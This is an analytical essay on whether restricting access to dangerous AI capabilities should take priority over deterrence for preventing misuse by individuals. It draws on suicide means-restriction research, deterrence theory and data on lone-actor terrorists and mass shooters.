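# Restricting access or deterring offenders: what means restriction evidence says about AI misuse by individuals

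## What is means restriction, and why is it being compared with deterrence for AI misuse?

Societies control violence mostly by punishing it afterwards, and the prospect of punishment should deter other people. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) write in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that law enforcement tends to find and punish crimes and does less to preempt them. This approach has never stopped everyone, but it has been tolerable partly because one person acting alone could usually do only limited damage. It works less well if a single person who does not fear punishment can do very large harm, because the threat does not deter them and the penalty comes too late for the victims.

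Some people who build AI systems expect that situation to arise. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, observes that a disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably cannot release a plague, and fears that AI will supply the missing skill. (Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a company that sells access to such systems.)

Means restriction is a public health approach to people whom threats do not deter. It makes a method of causing harm less available or less lethal, without trying to change anyone's wish to use it. For example, a government that bans the most toxic pesticides makes them harder to get in farming districts but does not address the despair there. Researchers have studied means restriction most closely in suicide prevention. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) examined 20 systematic reviews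 covering 179 studies from 32 countries. They concluded that several forms of restriction work, though they rated 12 of the 20 reviews "critically low" in quality. The question here is whether this evidence, together with what criminologists know about weapons and crime, supports limiting access to dangerous AI capabilities.

### The terms

One worry about restriction is that people will find a way round it. Substitution means using a different method because the first became harder to get, as when a person who cannot obtain a pesticide turns to a medicine. Displacement means moving the same act to another place, time, target or supplier because something blocked the first, as when a buyer turned away by one shop goes to another in the next town. In their review, Steeg and colleagues looked separately for displacement (deaths at nearby sites) and substitution (deaths by other methods). The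 distinction matters because applying the same restriction more widely can deal with displacement but does nothing about substitution.

The population-level outcome matters most. This is the total rate of a harm across a whole population, by every method. If a ban prevents 100 pesticide deaths a year but 30 of those people die by another method, the population-level outcome is 70 fewer deaths. Studies do not always measure this. The review by Steeg and colleagues used the suicide rate by the restricted method as its main outcome and the overall suicide rate as a secondary one, and only 14 of the 20 reviews it covered examined displacement or substitution. A large fall in deaths by one method is encouraging, but the argument about AI depends on a fall in total harm.

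Anderljung and Hazell define AI misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This excludes accidents and incompetence, so a fraudster who uses a language model to write messages posing as the victim's bank is misusing AI, but a doctor who trusts a chatbot's wrong answer is not. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery among the well-documented cases, but add that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Much of this is ordinary crime committed with new tools, and responding to it doesn't require a theory of attackers who can't be deterred. The case for restriction rests mainly on rarer and far more destructive acts.

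A lone actor plans and carries out an attack without direction or material help from a group. Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician who carried out bombings for years while the FBI searched for him, is a standard example. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995, does not qualify because it was an organised group. Lone actors can be skilled, as Kaczynski was, but the worry about AI mostly concerns people who lack skill.

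Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do a harmful task with AI, compared with the same person using other available sources. If a novice with an internet connection can complete two stages of a ten-stage task, and the same novice with an AI model can complete five, the uplift is three stages. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, define it more loosely as the ability of AI systems to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise, which describes the system more than the change in its user. The comparison with other sources is worth keeping because a model that can recite a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook and can follow it.

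### Punishment, denial and restriction

Deterrence theory took its modern shape during the Cold War. In *Deterrence and Defense*, the political scientist Glenn Snyder (1961) set out to relate discouraging attacks to fighting them off. Torsvoll (2017), in a review of the book, credits Snyder with being the first to separate deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial, one of the theory's basic distinctions.

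Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an act by threatening a penalty afterwards. Glenn Snyder's main example was nuclear retaliation, and an everyday one is a prison sentence. Deterrence by denial means discouraging an act by making it look unlikely to succeed. An army can do this by placing troops where an invader would have to fight through them, and a bank can do it with a vault that would-be robbers can see. Both work by influencing someone's decision. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, quotes Snyder as saying that deterrence works on the enemy's "intentions", while defence reduces the enemy's "capability".

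Yamashita also gives a simple model of the decision, taken from the political scientist Alexander George. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the would-be attacker believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability of retaliation, C the cost to the attacker, R the damage the attacker expects to suffer, and B the benefit of attacking. At p = 0.5 the two sides carry equal weight, and the threat works if the losses look bigger than the gain. A higher p or a heavier penalty makes it work better.

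If a lone actor expects to die in the attack and does not mind, C + R is zero in that person's eyes. No value of p can then make the left side larger than the right, so more police and surer arrest change nothing. Another problem is that the right side counts the benefit only if retaliation does not come. That assumption fits a state that would lose the territory it had seized, but not someone who wants the deaths themselves or the notoriety, because a later arrest takes neither away. B therefore keeps its full value for such a person, and the expected punishment has to outweigh all of it.

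From here on, an undeterrable actor means a person whose decision no credible threat of punishment would change. Deterrence by denial can still work on such a person, since someone who is indifferent to dying may care a great deal about failing. How many attackers are undeterrable in this sense is a question for criminology, and the limits of punishment vary a good deal between kinds of offender.

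Means restriction differs from punishment and denial because it can work without influencing a person's decision. A threat of punishment works only if the person knows about the penalty and cares about it. Denial works only if the person notices the obstacle and cares about succeeding. A pesticide ban still affects someone who has never heard of it and weighs nothing in a moment of crisis, because the product on the shelf is less toxic. In Snyder's terms, restriction is closer to defence, since it acts on capability. But the fit is loose, because defence, as Torsvoll explains it, is military action that limits a country's losses after deterrence has failed, while restriction takes effect before any attack begins.

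Real measures often combine these mechanisms. A locked gun cabinet stops a person who tries the door, and it may also discourage a person who knows about the lock from trying. Snyder, quoted by Yamashita, conceded that there is no "absolutely sharp distinction" between punishment and denial, and the same is true of denial and restriction. An AI service that refuses dangerous requests restricts the user who asks. Once its refusals are widely known, they may also deter others from asking, and if the company keeps records that the police can obtain, users who ask face a threat of punishment too. If misuse fell after a company introduced such a service, the fall alone would not show whether restriction, denial or punishment had caused it. The difference matters because only restriction would work on people who neither know the rules nor fear the police.

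### The argument in five premises

Some writing on AI and security already argues for restriction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) holds that states can restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, which works on their intent. It argues that rogue actors are less predictable, so governments should limit those actors' capabilities. This is Snyder's contrast between intentions and capability, with a different remedy for each kind of opponent. However, the paper uses "rogue actors" to mean terrorist groups and small pariah states, and its model is the control of nuclear material. Applying the same reasoning to one person acting alone is a further step. The evidence on suicide is relevant to that step because it concerns restrictions that have to stop individuals.

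Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI gives individuals a capacity for harm that only groups or states once had.
2. Some individuals are undeterrable.
3. Restricting a means of harm lowers total harm, even though some people substitute another means.
4. Developers and governments can restrict dangerous AI capabilities in the relevant way, so that the people in question cannot simply get them elsewhere.
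5. The cost of doing so, including the loss of legitimate uses, is acceptable.

Therefore restricting access should come first, ahead of deterrence, in preventing AI misuse by individuals.

These claims are separate, and good evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Testing premise 1, on individual capacity, requires experiments that compare people with and without AI on the tasks an attack would involve. Results so far are mixed. Chan and colleagues judge that AI mainly gives lone actors information and help with troubleshooting, and that inexperience and the physical work still hold them back.

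Premise 2, on undeterrable people, does not depend on AI. The argument also requires that AI at least occasionally makes one of these people dangerous. Amodei considers the best objection to the whole worry to be that a disturbed individual may lack the patience for a project of several months, or have no interest in biological weapons. Amodei replies that such a motive, however rare, "only has to materialize once". That is a fair reply if the potential harm is enormous, but it does not help estimate how likely such a case is.

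The evidence for premise 3, that restriction lowers total harm, comes from comparing death rates before and after a restriction, or between places with and without one. According to *Means restriction for suicide prevention* (2012), a review article in the medical journal *The Lancet*, when a method is restricted, many people do not seek another, and the people who do seek one tend to use less lethal methods. This is by far the best-supported premise when applied to suicide, but applying it to attacks on other people requires separate evidence.

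Whether anyone can restrict AI capabilities (premise 4) is a technical and institutional question. The usual proposal is managed access, which means letting people use a capability only through a service that can check, log, limit or refuse them. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a system that would release answers in a sensitive category, such as advanced virology, only to users whose verified credentials match it, but leaves open how to verify users and where to draw the categories. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after testing them and being unable to rule out that they could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. So companies can restrict their own products and are sometimes willing to. But the restrictions may not hold against a determined user, and they may matter little if a comparable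 open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter) is available.

Premise 5 is partly a value judgement. Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones, a problem that Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They recommend that decision-makers weigh the harm from misuse against the value of use, and consider how precisely a measure targets misuse. Capability restrictions are often poorly targeted. For example, a question about breaking into a network may come from a criminal or from someone whose job is to protect it, and the developer usually cannot tell which. Anderljung and Hazell therefore generally prefer measures that limit the harm or respond to it afterwards, and would turn to restriction when those measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and a well-targeted restriction exists.

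The conclusion of the five-premise argument is stronger than theirs, and it does not quite follow even if all five premises are true. Saying that restriction should come first requires comparing it with the alternatives, and deterrence might still prevent more harm for the same money in some areas. There is also a choice about what to restrict. For AI systems that can predict toxic molecules, Anderljung and Hazell suggest that controls outside AI, such as having chemical synthesis companies screen their orders, probably play an even more important role. Such screening is also means restriction, and it is closer to the practice that public health researchers have studied because it limits access to a physical thing.

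The comparison between suicide prevention and AI misuse is an analogy that has not been tested for AI. The restrictions reviewed by Steeg and colleagues involved physical barriers, medicines, pesticides, gas and firearms. None of them withheld a skill or an explanation, and they were meant to prevent suicides, not killings of other people. The analogy is a reason to take seriously the idea that changing what people are able to do can reduce harm even if their intentions stay the same. However, that effect cannot be measured in the same way for AI. Suicide is common enough for researchers to compare one year's rate with the next, whereas AI-assisted attacks on the scale that worries Amodei have no annual rate that could show the effect of a restriction.

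## When does the threat of punishment work, and does it work on people who attack alone?

The standard account of deterrence comes from economics. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), Gary Becker argued that a useful theory of crime can do without special explanations such as psychological inadequacy or inherited traits. It can treat crime like any other choice that economists study: people offend when they expect to gain more by it than by staying within the law. In the simplest version of the model, a person refrains when

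p × S > G

where p is the probability of punishment, S its severity (how much the person would mind it) and G what the person expects to gain. Unlike Alexander George's inequality for states, this one counts the gain in full, since a thief may have spent the money before the police arrive.

Suppose a fraudster expects to make $20,000 from a scam and would mind a conviction as much as losing $150,000. If the chance of conviction is 10%, the expected cost is $15,000 and the scam looks worthwhile. If the chance doubles to 20%, the expected cost rises to $30,000 and the fraudster doesn't attempt it. Doubling the penalty to $300,000 while keeping the chance at 10% gives the same expected cost. In the model, certainty and severity are interchangeable, so a government that wanted to save money on police could catch fewer offenders and punish them more harshly.

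Suppose someone is planning an attack in a public place. Money is an awkward unit here, so let the attack be worth 100 points to this person and life imprisonment be a loss of 1,000. The police will certainly identify the attacker, so p is 1. Someone who expected to survive would face a loss of 1,000 against a gain of 100, and would refrain. But a dead attacker cannot serve a sentence, so if the attacker expects a 5% chance of surviving, the expected loss falls to 50 and the attack goes ahead. If the attacker is sure of dying, the expected loss is zero. The severity term has collapsed, as the cost terms did in George's model. This calculation describes someone who wants to die or does not count death as a loss. For most people, the prospect of dying would itself be a loss far above 100 points.

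### Certainty and severity

The criminologist Daniel Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, reviewed studies of how well punishment deters crime. The studies of police presence consistently found that enlarging a force or moving its officers to different places deterred crime. Studies of increases in already long prison sentences found a modest effect at most. Nagin judged that the research on capital punishment offers no useful information on whether it deters crime.

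More police mainly raise p, and longer sentences raise S, so the two are less interchangeable in practice than the simple model implies. This is plausibly because people who don't expect to get caught have little reason to care about the sentence. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a bulletin based on Nagin's work, says that even draconian punishment deters poorly if criminals see little chance of arrest. In a later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, Nagin narrowed the principle from the certainty of punishment to the certainty of apprehension. Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

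Durlauf and Nagin call the evidence for substantial deterrent effects overwhelming, and treat the police as the most important actors because detection and arrest depend on them. These works are not fully independent, since Nagin wrote or co-wrote three of them and a fourth is based on his work. Still, the basic finding rests on many separate studies of policing and is about as solid as anything in this field.

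The evidence from policing studies has weaknesses that matter for lone attackers. The studies use police presence as a stand-in for the probability of arrest. An officer on the corner makes arrest more likely, but also makes a robbery look likely to fail, which is deterrence by denial. The studies cannot easily separate the two effects, and the more of the deterrence that comes from denial, the weaker the evidence that the threat of punishment works.

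The theory also concerns how likely offenders think they are to be punished, and Nagin lists measuring those beliefs among the priorities for future research. Tyler reports that studies of perceived certainty usually find a significant influence on behaviour. But people who have offended and got away with it have good reason to rate the risk as low, so part of the correlation may arise because offending changes beliefs about risk.

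The findings on severity come largely from sentences that were already long. Someone who isn't deterred by 20 years in prison may not be deterred by 25 either, but that doesn't mean one year would deter people as well as 20. Nagin lists the effect of shorter sentences as another open question.

A fall in crime after a police force expands shows that a somewhat higher risk of being caught can deter people who were only just willing to offend, but it is little evidence about people who were much more determined. Public mass shootings still happen even though the attackers have almost no chance of escaping identification, so the certainty of being caught is not enough to deter everyone.

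### What deterrence needs

The threat of punishment can deter a person only if they know about it, the authorities can work out who was responsible (attribution), and the person has something to lose that the authorities can take away. The person must also make a deliberate choice and give that loss some weight. In *Deterring Terrorism*, the political scientists Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva (2006) add that the threat must be credible, and so must the implied promise to leave the person alone if they hold back.

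Several studies provide data relevant to these conditions. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) covers 119 lone-actor terrorists. *Similar crimes, similar behaviors?* (Gill, Silver and colleagues, 2021) extends that data to 2014, keeps the 71 cases in the United States and compares them with 115 people who each killed at least four others in public. The Violence Project database covers American mass public shootings, defined as incidents in which someone kills four or more people with firearms, mostly in public and not as part of another crime such as robbery. *Trends and Recommendations* (2026), by the database's founders, Peterson and Densley, counts 198 shootings by 202 people between 1966 and 2025.

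Two American government agencies have done similar work. The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined 63 attackers from 2000 to 2013, relying almost entirely on police files. The Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (National Threat Assessment Center, 2023) covers 173 attacks from 2016 to 2020 in which at least three people were hurt or killed.

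Some people in these samples did not act strictly alone. In the 2021 comparison by Gill and colleagues, 44% of the terrorists had met face to face with people who shared their ideology, and 21% had help getting weapons.

Ignorance of the threat can hardly explain the attacks, since nearly everyone knows that murder leads to prison, and many of these attackers had already dealt with the justice system. Peterson and Densley report that 58% of the mass shooters had done so. In the 2021 comparison, 58% of the terrorists and 43% of the mass murderers had criminal convictions. The FBI figure is lower, at 35% of adult attackers. The National Threat Assessment Center found that federal law barred a third of the attackers it studied from having a firearm, and that 38 of them used one anyway, so the threat of a further penalty had failed to deter those 38 even before they attacked.

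Mass shooters are easy to identify too. According to Peterson and Densley, 55% of them had a direct connection with the place they attacked, and in factories and warehouses all of them did. The National Institute of Justice's *Public Mass Shootings* (2022), which summarises an earlier version of the database, adds that about 70% knew at least some of their victims. They attacked in person, in front of witnesses who often knew their names, so p is already close to its maximum for the lone attackers on whom researchers have the best data. Attackers who work at a distance are harder to identify, as the long search for Theodore Kaczynski showed, and attribution is harder still for much online crime.

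### Something to lose

It is unclear whether people who attack alone have anything to lose from punishment, since many of them die in the attack. *Seasonality of Mass Shooting Events and Deaths by Suicide* cites 2024 research on how often mass shooters died by suicide or attempted it. The other sources measured suicidal intent in different ways.

| Source | People counted | What was measured | Share |
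|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and Densley | 202 US mass shooters, 1966–2025 | Death by suicide during the incident | 35.5% |
| Peterson and Densley | The same 202 | Provoking a lethal police response | 20% |
| National Institute of Justice | 172 US mass shooters, 1966–2019 | Suicidality before the shooting | 30% |
| National Institute of Justice | The same 172 | Suicidality during the shooting but not before | 39% |
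| FBI study | 63 US active shooters, 2000–2013 | Suicidal thoughts or behaviour at some time before the attack | 48% |
| *Seasonality* | US mass shooters, 2000–2019 | Death by suicide or an attempt | 40.5% |

More than half of the mass shooters in the largest count either killed themselves or provoked the police into killing them, and Peterson and Densley note that suicide by the perpetrator is rare in most other forms of homicide. They write that mass shootings often resemble suicide crises with violence towards others "layered on top". *Seasonality* offers some support for this comparison. Between 2014 and 2021, mass shootings and suicide deaths in the United States rose and fell together through the year, peaking in midsummer and reaching their lowest in midwinter. Many things change with the seasons, so this is weaker evidence than the case files, but it does not depend on anyone's interpretation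 of an attacker's state of mind.

If the resemblance is real, it supports the analogy with means restriction, because at least some people who attack others would be in a similar condition to people at risk of suicide. But they might not respond to a restriction in the same way.

The figures are uncertain. In the FBI study, 30 of the 63 attackers had been suicidal, five had not, and the researchers lacked enough evidence to classify the other 28, so the true share could be anything from 48% to 92%. Silver and colleagues also report that their 63 cases were more likely to end in the attacker's suicide than the 97 cases they left out from the same period.

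The trend is also unclear. *Seasonality* reports that the share of mass shooters who died by suicide or attempted it was nearly twice as high from 2000 to 2019 as in the previous two decades. But the two versions of the Violence Project database imply about 66 suicides among the first 172 shooters and about 72 among 202. That would mean only about six of the 30 shooters added since died by suicide, although revisions to older cases could account for part of the difference.

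It is also hard to infer from an attacker's suicide that they were indifferent to punishment. A person who dies by suicide as the police close in may have planned it for months, or may have hoped to escape and then chosen death over prison. In the model these are opposite cases, because the second person minded prison very much but misjudged the odds of escaping it. The 39% who, as far as anyone could tell, became suicidal only during the shooting probably include both. Clearer signs of a settled intention to die are less common. The National Threat Assessment Center found that nearly a quarter of the attackers it studied had sent final messages, such as goodbyes or suicide notes, and that 18 had performed final acts, such as giving away possessions or transferring a home to relatives.

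The threat of punishment can also fail to deter people who don't want to die. Just under half of the 202 shooters neither killed themselves nor provoked a lethal police response. Most of these people must have faced near-certain arrest and a very long sentence, and they attacked anyway. Either they valued the attack more than their freedom or they didn't think about the sentence. The threat failed to deter them in either case, so the suicide figures alone would understate how often it failed among the people who attacked.

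An offender can also lose a job, a family and a place in the community. Clemmow, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence*, sorted 183 American offenders (68 terrorists and 115 mass murderers) into three clusters by background. Of the 64 in the "unstable" cluster, 92% were under chronic stress, 67% had a mental illness and 48% were unemployed. The 64 in the "criminal" cluster all had previous convictions. Of the 55 in the "stable" cluster, none had chronic stress, 11% were unemployed and 7% had been to prison. Nearly half of the terrorists were in the stable cluster, compared with about a fifth of the mass murderers. Many ideological attackers therefore seem to have had a good deal to lose and attacked anyway.

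*The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with a sample of the general population. The terrorists were more often unemployed, had lower self-control and were less likely to have children. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the fear of losing a job or family deters other people. But unemployment and isolation can also add to the grievances that lead to violence, so the same pattern could appear even if deterrence had no effect.

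### Deliberate choice

The threat of punishment can deter only people who consider an attack in advance, and most lone attackers do. Gill and colleagues concluded from their 119 cases that lone-actor terrorist events were rarely sudden or impulsive. In the comparison with mass murderers, a third of the terrorists had made dry runs or scouted the target, compared with 4% of the mass murderers, and half had stockpiled weapons, compared with a third of the mass murderers. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* similarly describes such violence as intended and purposeful, the end of a long path. However, Gill adds in a later summary of the research, *Lone-actor terrorism*, that this "may be changing".

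In the best-known figure on planning, Silver and colleagues report that 77% of active shooters spent a week or longer planning. They could determine the planning time in only 34 of the 63 cases, so 77% is about 26 people. They had also already excluded attacks that looked spontaneous, such as fights that escalated. The study is therefore good evidence that planned attacks usually take at least a week to plan, but it doesn't show how many attacks are planned.

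Someone may spend months planning how to carry out an attack and never seriously reconsider whether to do it. According to the National Institute of Justice summary, more than 80% of mass shooters were in crisis beforehand, which would make it hard to weigh a gain against a distant punishment. Psychosis played a primary role in about 10% of cases and a minor one in nearly a third, so it explains less than people often suppose.

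Many attackers also tell people about their plans beforehand, which someone bent on avoiding capture would not do. In *Similar crimes, similar behaviors?*, 59% of the terrorists and 31% of the mass murderers had told family or friends of their intentions. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) found that nearly half of 170 mass shooters had leaked their plans. Leaking was associated with suicidality and with having received counselling, and the researchers suggest that it may be best understood as a cry for help. If so, some of these people had not finally decided to attack and could still have been dissuaded, though not necessarily by the threat of prison.

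Both Gill and colleagues' comparison and the Violence Project database rely on public sources such as news reports and court records, which cover some attacks far more fully than others. The comparison also counts missing information as a "no", which can greatly lower its percentages. About two-thirds of the terrorists whose education was known had some university experience, but counting the unknowns as "no" reduces the figure to 44%. Percentages for private matters, such as stress or isolation, are probably too low for the same reason.

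Attackers' motives affect how much the threat of punishment has to outweigh. Half of the attackers in the Secret Service study were retaliating for perceived wrongs in their personal, domestic or working lives, and a quarter held hateful or conspiratorial beliefs. Some also want to be remembered. According to the National Institute of Justice summary, 22% of mass shooters had studied earlier shooters and 23% left something behind, such as a manifesto. For attackers who want fame, a trial may even add to what they gain.

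### The case for deterring terrorists

Trager and Zagorcheva argue against the view that traditional deterrence does not work on terrorists, which became common after the attacks of September 2001 and which the American government itself declared. They identify three reasons for this view and think all of them are mistaken or overstated: that terrorists are irrational, that they are willing to die, and that they have no "return address" against which a state can retaliate.

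They reply to the objection that terrorists are irrational by arguing that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose tactics that serve them. In their account, suicide attacks spread because earlier ones had succeeded in coercing democracies. Deterrence can also work on people who reason imperfectly, as long as what they stand to gain or lose has enough influence on what they do.

The willingness to die is, in their view, the most serious difficulty for deterrence, and they answer it in several ways. A large attack needs financiers, suppliers and organisers as well as an attacker, and some of these people value their lives and property highly. An attack also has many stages, and a participant will stop at any stage where the risk of detection and punishment outweighs the benefit of success multiplied by its probability. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to someone. If the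 chance of success is 20% at the start and 80% on the last evening, the project is worth 20 at first and 80 at the end. A risk of punishment equivalent to a loss of 30 would stop the project at the start but not at the end. Early threats can therefore work even if they are milder and less certain. People who would die for certain success may still be unwilling to begin an attack that will probably fail.

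To deter the most committed people, Trager and Zagorcheva propose threatening their cause instead of them personally. Their main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, an armed movement in the southern Philippines. The American and Philippine governments accommodated some of its political aims, and could stop doing so if the group cooperated with al-Qaida. A powerful state can damage a movement's prospects without finding its members, so the lack of a return address doesn't rule out this kind of threat.

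These arguments are persuasive for groups, but much of the reasoning doesn't apply to individuals. Trager and Zagorcheva say that groups are usually rational in this sense, though not necessarily every individual who takes part. A lone actor has no financier or state sponsor for a government to threaten, and no peace agreement to lose. Lone actors who belong to a wider movement may care what happens to it, but a government can hardly negotiate with the movement over the actions of a stranger who has read its literature.

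The argument about stages holds up better for lone actors. A lone actor who cares about success also faces a long project that may fail, and has nobody to take over a part that proves too difficult. Lone actors are easier to stop in one way, because a group can replace a frightened recruit, while discouraging a lone actor ends that attack. But the discouragement comes mostly from fear of failure, which is deterrence by denial rather than punishment. It would weaken if AI made people more confident that they could complete an attack, whether or not that confidence was justified.

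Both sides of this dispute often cite attackers who choose softer targets. E-International Relations summarises the view of terrorism scholar Boaz Ganor that protecting particular targets works in the short term, but in the long run often moves attacks to places, countries or methods with weaker defences. This displacement is evidence against the idea that terrorists are indifferent to consequences, because someone who avoids guards is weighing the chance of failure. But it also means that total harm may not fall.

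Mass shooters seem to compare possible targets less. Peterson and Densley's figures for insiders suggest that many choose a place because of a grievance or a connection. Nearly nine in ten attackers at schools and universities were insiders, often familiar with the security procedures and able to get past them, but 80% of attackers in shops were outsiders. A well-guarded building might deter an attacker with no tie to it, but would have much less effect on an angry employee.

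### The people who do not appear in the data

All of these samples consist of people who attacked or were caught planning to, so they exclude anyone deterred by the thought of prison. Suppose 1,000 people a year seriously consider a mass killing and fear of punishment stops 990 of them. A researcher would find ten attackers. If only 20 people had considered it and fear of punishment had stopped ten, the researcher would also find ten. Punishment deterred 99% of people in the first case and half in the second, but a researcher couldn't distinguish the two cases by studying only the attackers, in however much detail.

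The suicide figures cover only people whom deterrence, conscience, fear of failure and the intervention of friends did not stop, so they don't show what share of dangerous people are undeterrable. Some datasets are even more selective. The first release of *Introducing Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings (SISMS)*, a dataset of 175 perpetrators, includes only cases with documented warning signs. That suits research into how to spot attackers, but it can't show how many people the law had already discouraged.

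Studies of lone attackers leave out people who were deterred, so they cannot show that the threat of punishment generally fails, but the attacks that did happen show that it sometimes does. To measure how often, researchers would need to follow people who had considered an attack, including those who never acted, and compare places or periods with different risks of arrest. It is hard to see how such a study could succeed when attacks are so rare and arrest is already close to certain.

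### Which kinds of misuser can punishment reach?

Fraudsters and hackers who want money are the best candidates for deterrence. They need to stay alive and free to enjoy the proceeds, so S is large, and they usually plan. But p is low, because an online offender can work under a false name from another country and may reasonably expect not to be caught. The research on certainty suggests that raising the chance of arrest would deter them more than lengthening sentences they don't expect to serve. This is an inference from other kinds of crime, though. The studies of police presence concern officers whom offenders might meet in person, which doesn't apply to a scammer on another continent.

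People who use AI to harass others, for instance by making sexual images of a classmate or former partner, often have a reputation, a job or a place at school that they would hate to lose. The victim may also have a good idea who did it. But some harassers act in anger, some may not realise they are committing a crime, and the expected penalty is probably low. Silver and colleagues found that 62% of the active shooters they studied had a history of abusive, harassing or oppressive conduct that had not led to a criminal charge. Active shooters are a very unusual group, but the finding illustrates how often such conduct goes uncharged. Harassers can probably be deterred where the rules are clear and enforcement is visible, though the evidence for this is again indirect.

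It is harder to judge whether the threat of punishment deters ideological attackers. Nearly half of the terrorists in Clemmow and colleagues' study had stable lives, and many prepared carefully, so they were capable of weighing consequences. But those who carried out attacks had evidently put the cause first. Punishment may stop less committed sympathisers, and it gives people who might supply weapons or money a reason to refuse. For committed individuals, convincing them that an attack would probably fail seems more promising than threatening them with prison. Trager and Zagorcheva support this with good theoretical arguments and evidence from organised groups, but it remains a reasonable guess for people acting entirely alone.

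Attackers who have decided to die are the clearest case of people whom the threat of punishment cannot deter. Such people almost certainly exist, and they are not rare among American mass shooters. This establishes the second premise of the argument for restriction, that some individuals are undeterrable. We don't know how many of the people who might attack are undeterrable, or whether they would use AI. The mass shooters used firearms and stood among their victims, where they were likely to die. Someone who released a pathogen or attacked a computer network from a distance could expect to survive, and so might care about prison. The shooting data may therefore overstate how many AI-assisted attackers would be undeterrable, although even a small number could matter if each could do enough damage.

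## Why do a few undeterred people matter more as dangerous ability spreads?

Deterrence that stops 99 out of 100 would-be attackers may be ample or hopelessly inadequate, depending on how many would-be attackers there are. For any one kind of attack,

expected attacks per year = N × w × u × s

where N is the number of people able to carry it out, w the share of them who want to in a given year (seriously enough to try if nothing discouraged them), u the share of those people whom the threat of punishment does not stop, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. If deterrence works on 99% of people, u is 1%.

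The result is a long-run average, so 0.5 means one attack every two years. The probability of at least one attack in a year is

1 − exp(−expected attacks)

because, when a great many people each have a tiny and independent chance of doing something, the chance that nobody does it is close to exp(−expected number). If the expected number is 0.5, there is a 61% chance of no attack and a 39% chance of one or more.

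The figures below are illustrative, not estimates. Only the number of people able to carry out an attack changes. The figures assume that one in a million of those people wants to attack in a given year, that the threat of punishment stops 99% of those who want to, and that half of all attempts succeed.

| Able people | Want to attack | Undeterred | Expected attacks per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
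|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 | 0.0005% | 0.005% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5% | 39% |
| 100 million | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 39% | 99% |

With 1,000 people capable of an attack, one happens every 200,000 years on average. With 100 million, one happens every two years, even though people are no more violent and the threat of punishment works just as well. To bring the annual chance in the last row down to 1%, deterrence would have to stop 99.98% of would-be attackers.

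In the first row, 1,000 able people would produce only one attack every 2,000 years even without deterrence, because so few of them want to attack. In the last row, removing deterrence would mean 50 attacks a year. The threat of punishment therefore prevents more attacks as ability spreads, so this argument is not a reason to stop punishing people. But the number of attacks it fails to prevent also grows.

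### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if almost everyone could cause mass destruction. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, which require materials that are very hard and expensive to produce. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, physics is different and a student can make a nuclear weapon from everyday materials. Scientists might try to keep the discovery secret, but others would soon make it independently. Governments might ban the materials, but people would already have them at home. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists, people seeking revenge and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

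Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable in this way, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be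 confident that it is false.

How many people capable of an attack a society can tolerate depends on how much damage each attack would do. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take a group of five semi-skilled people one year. If each group could make only a single small nuclear device, most cities would probably escape. If a group could instead make a pathogen that could kill billions after one release, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one group anywhere would have to succeed.

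Bostrom rejects a general halt to technological progress as unrealistic and ruinous, but slowing particular dangerous lines of research and speeding up protective ones could make sense. Changing people's motives would help surprisingly little. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people willing to cause mass destruction, might cut the risk they pose by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a new technology would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so devastating civilisation could take one willing person or thousands. Halving the residual saves civilisation only if the number needed lies between the residual's new size and its old one. The same reasoning applies to a policy that halves the number of people able to cause such destruction.

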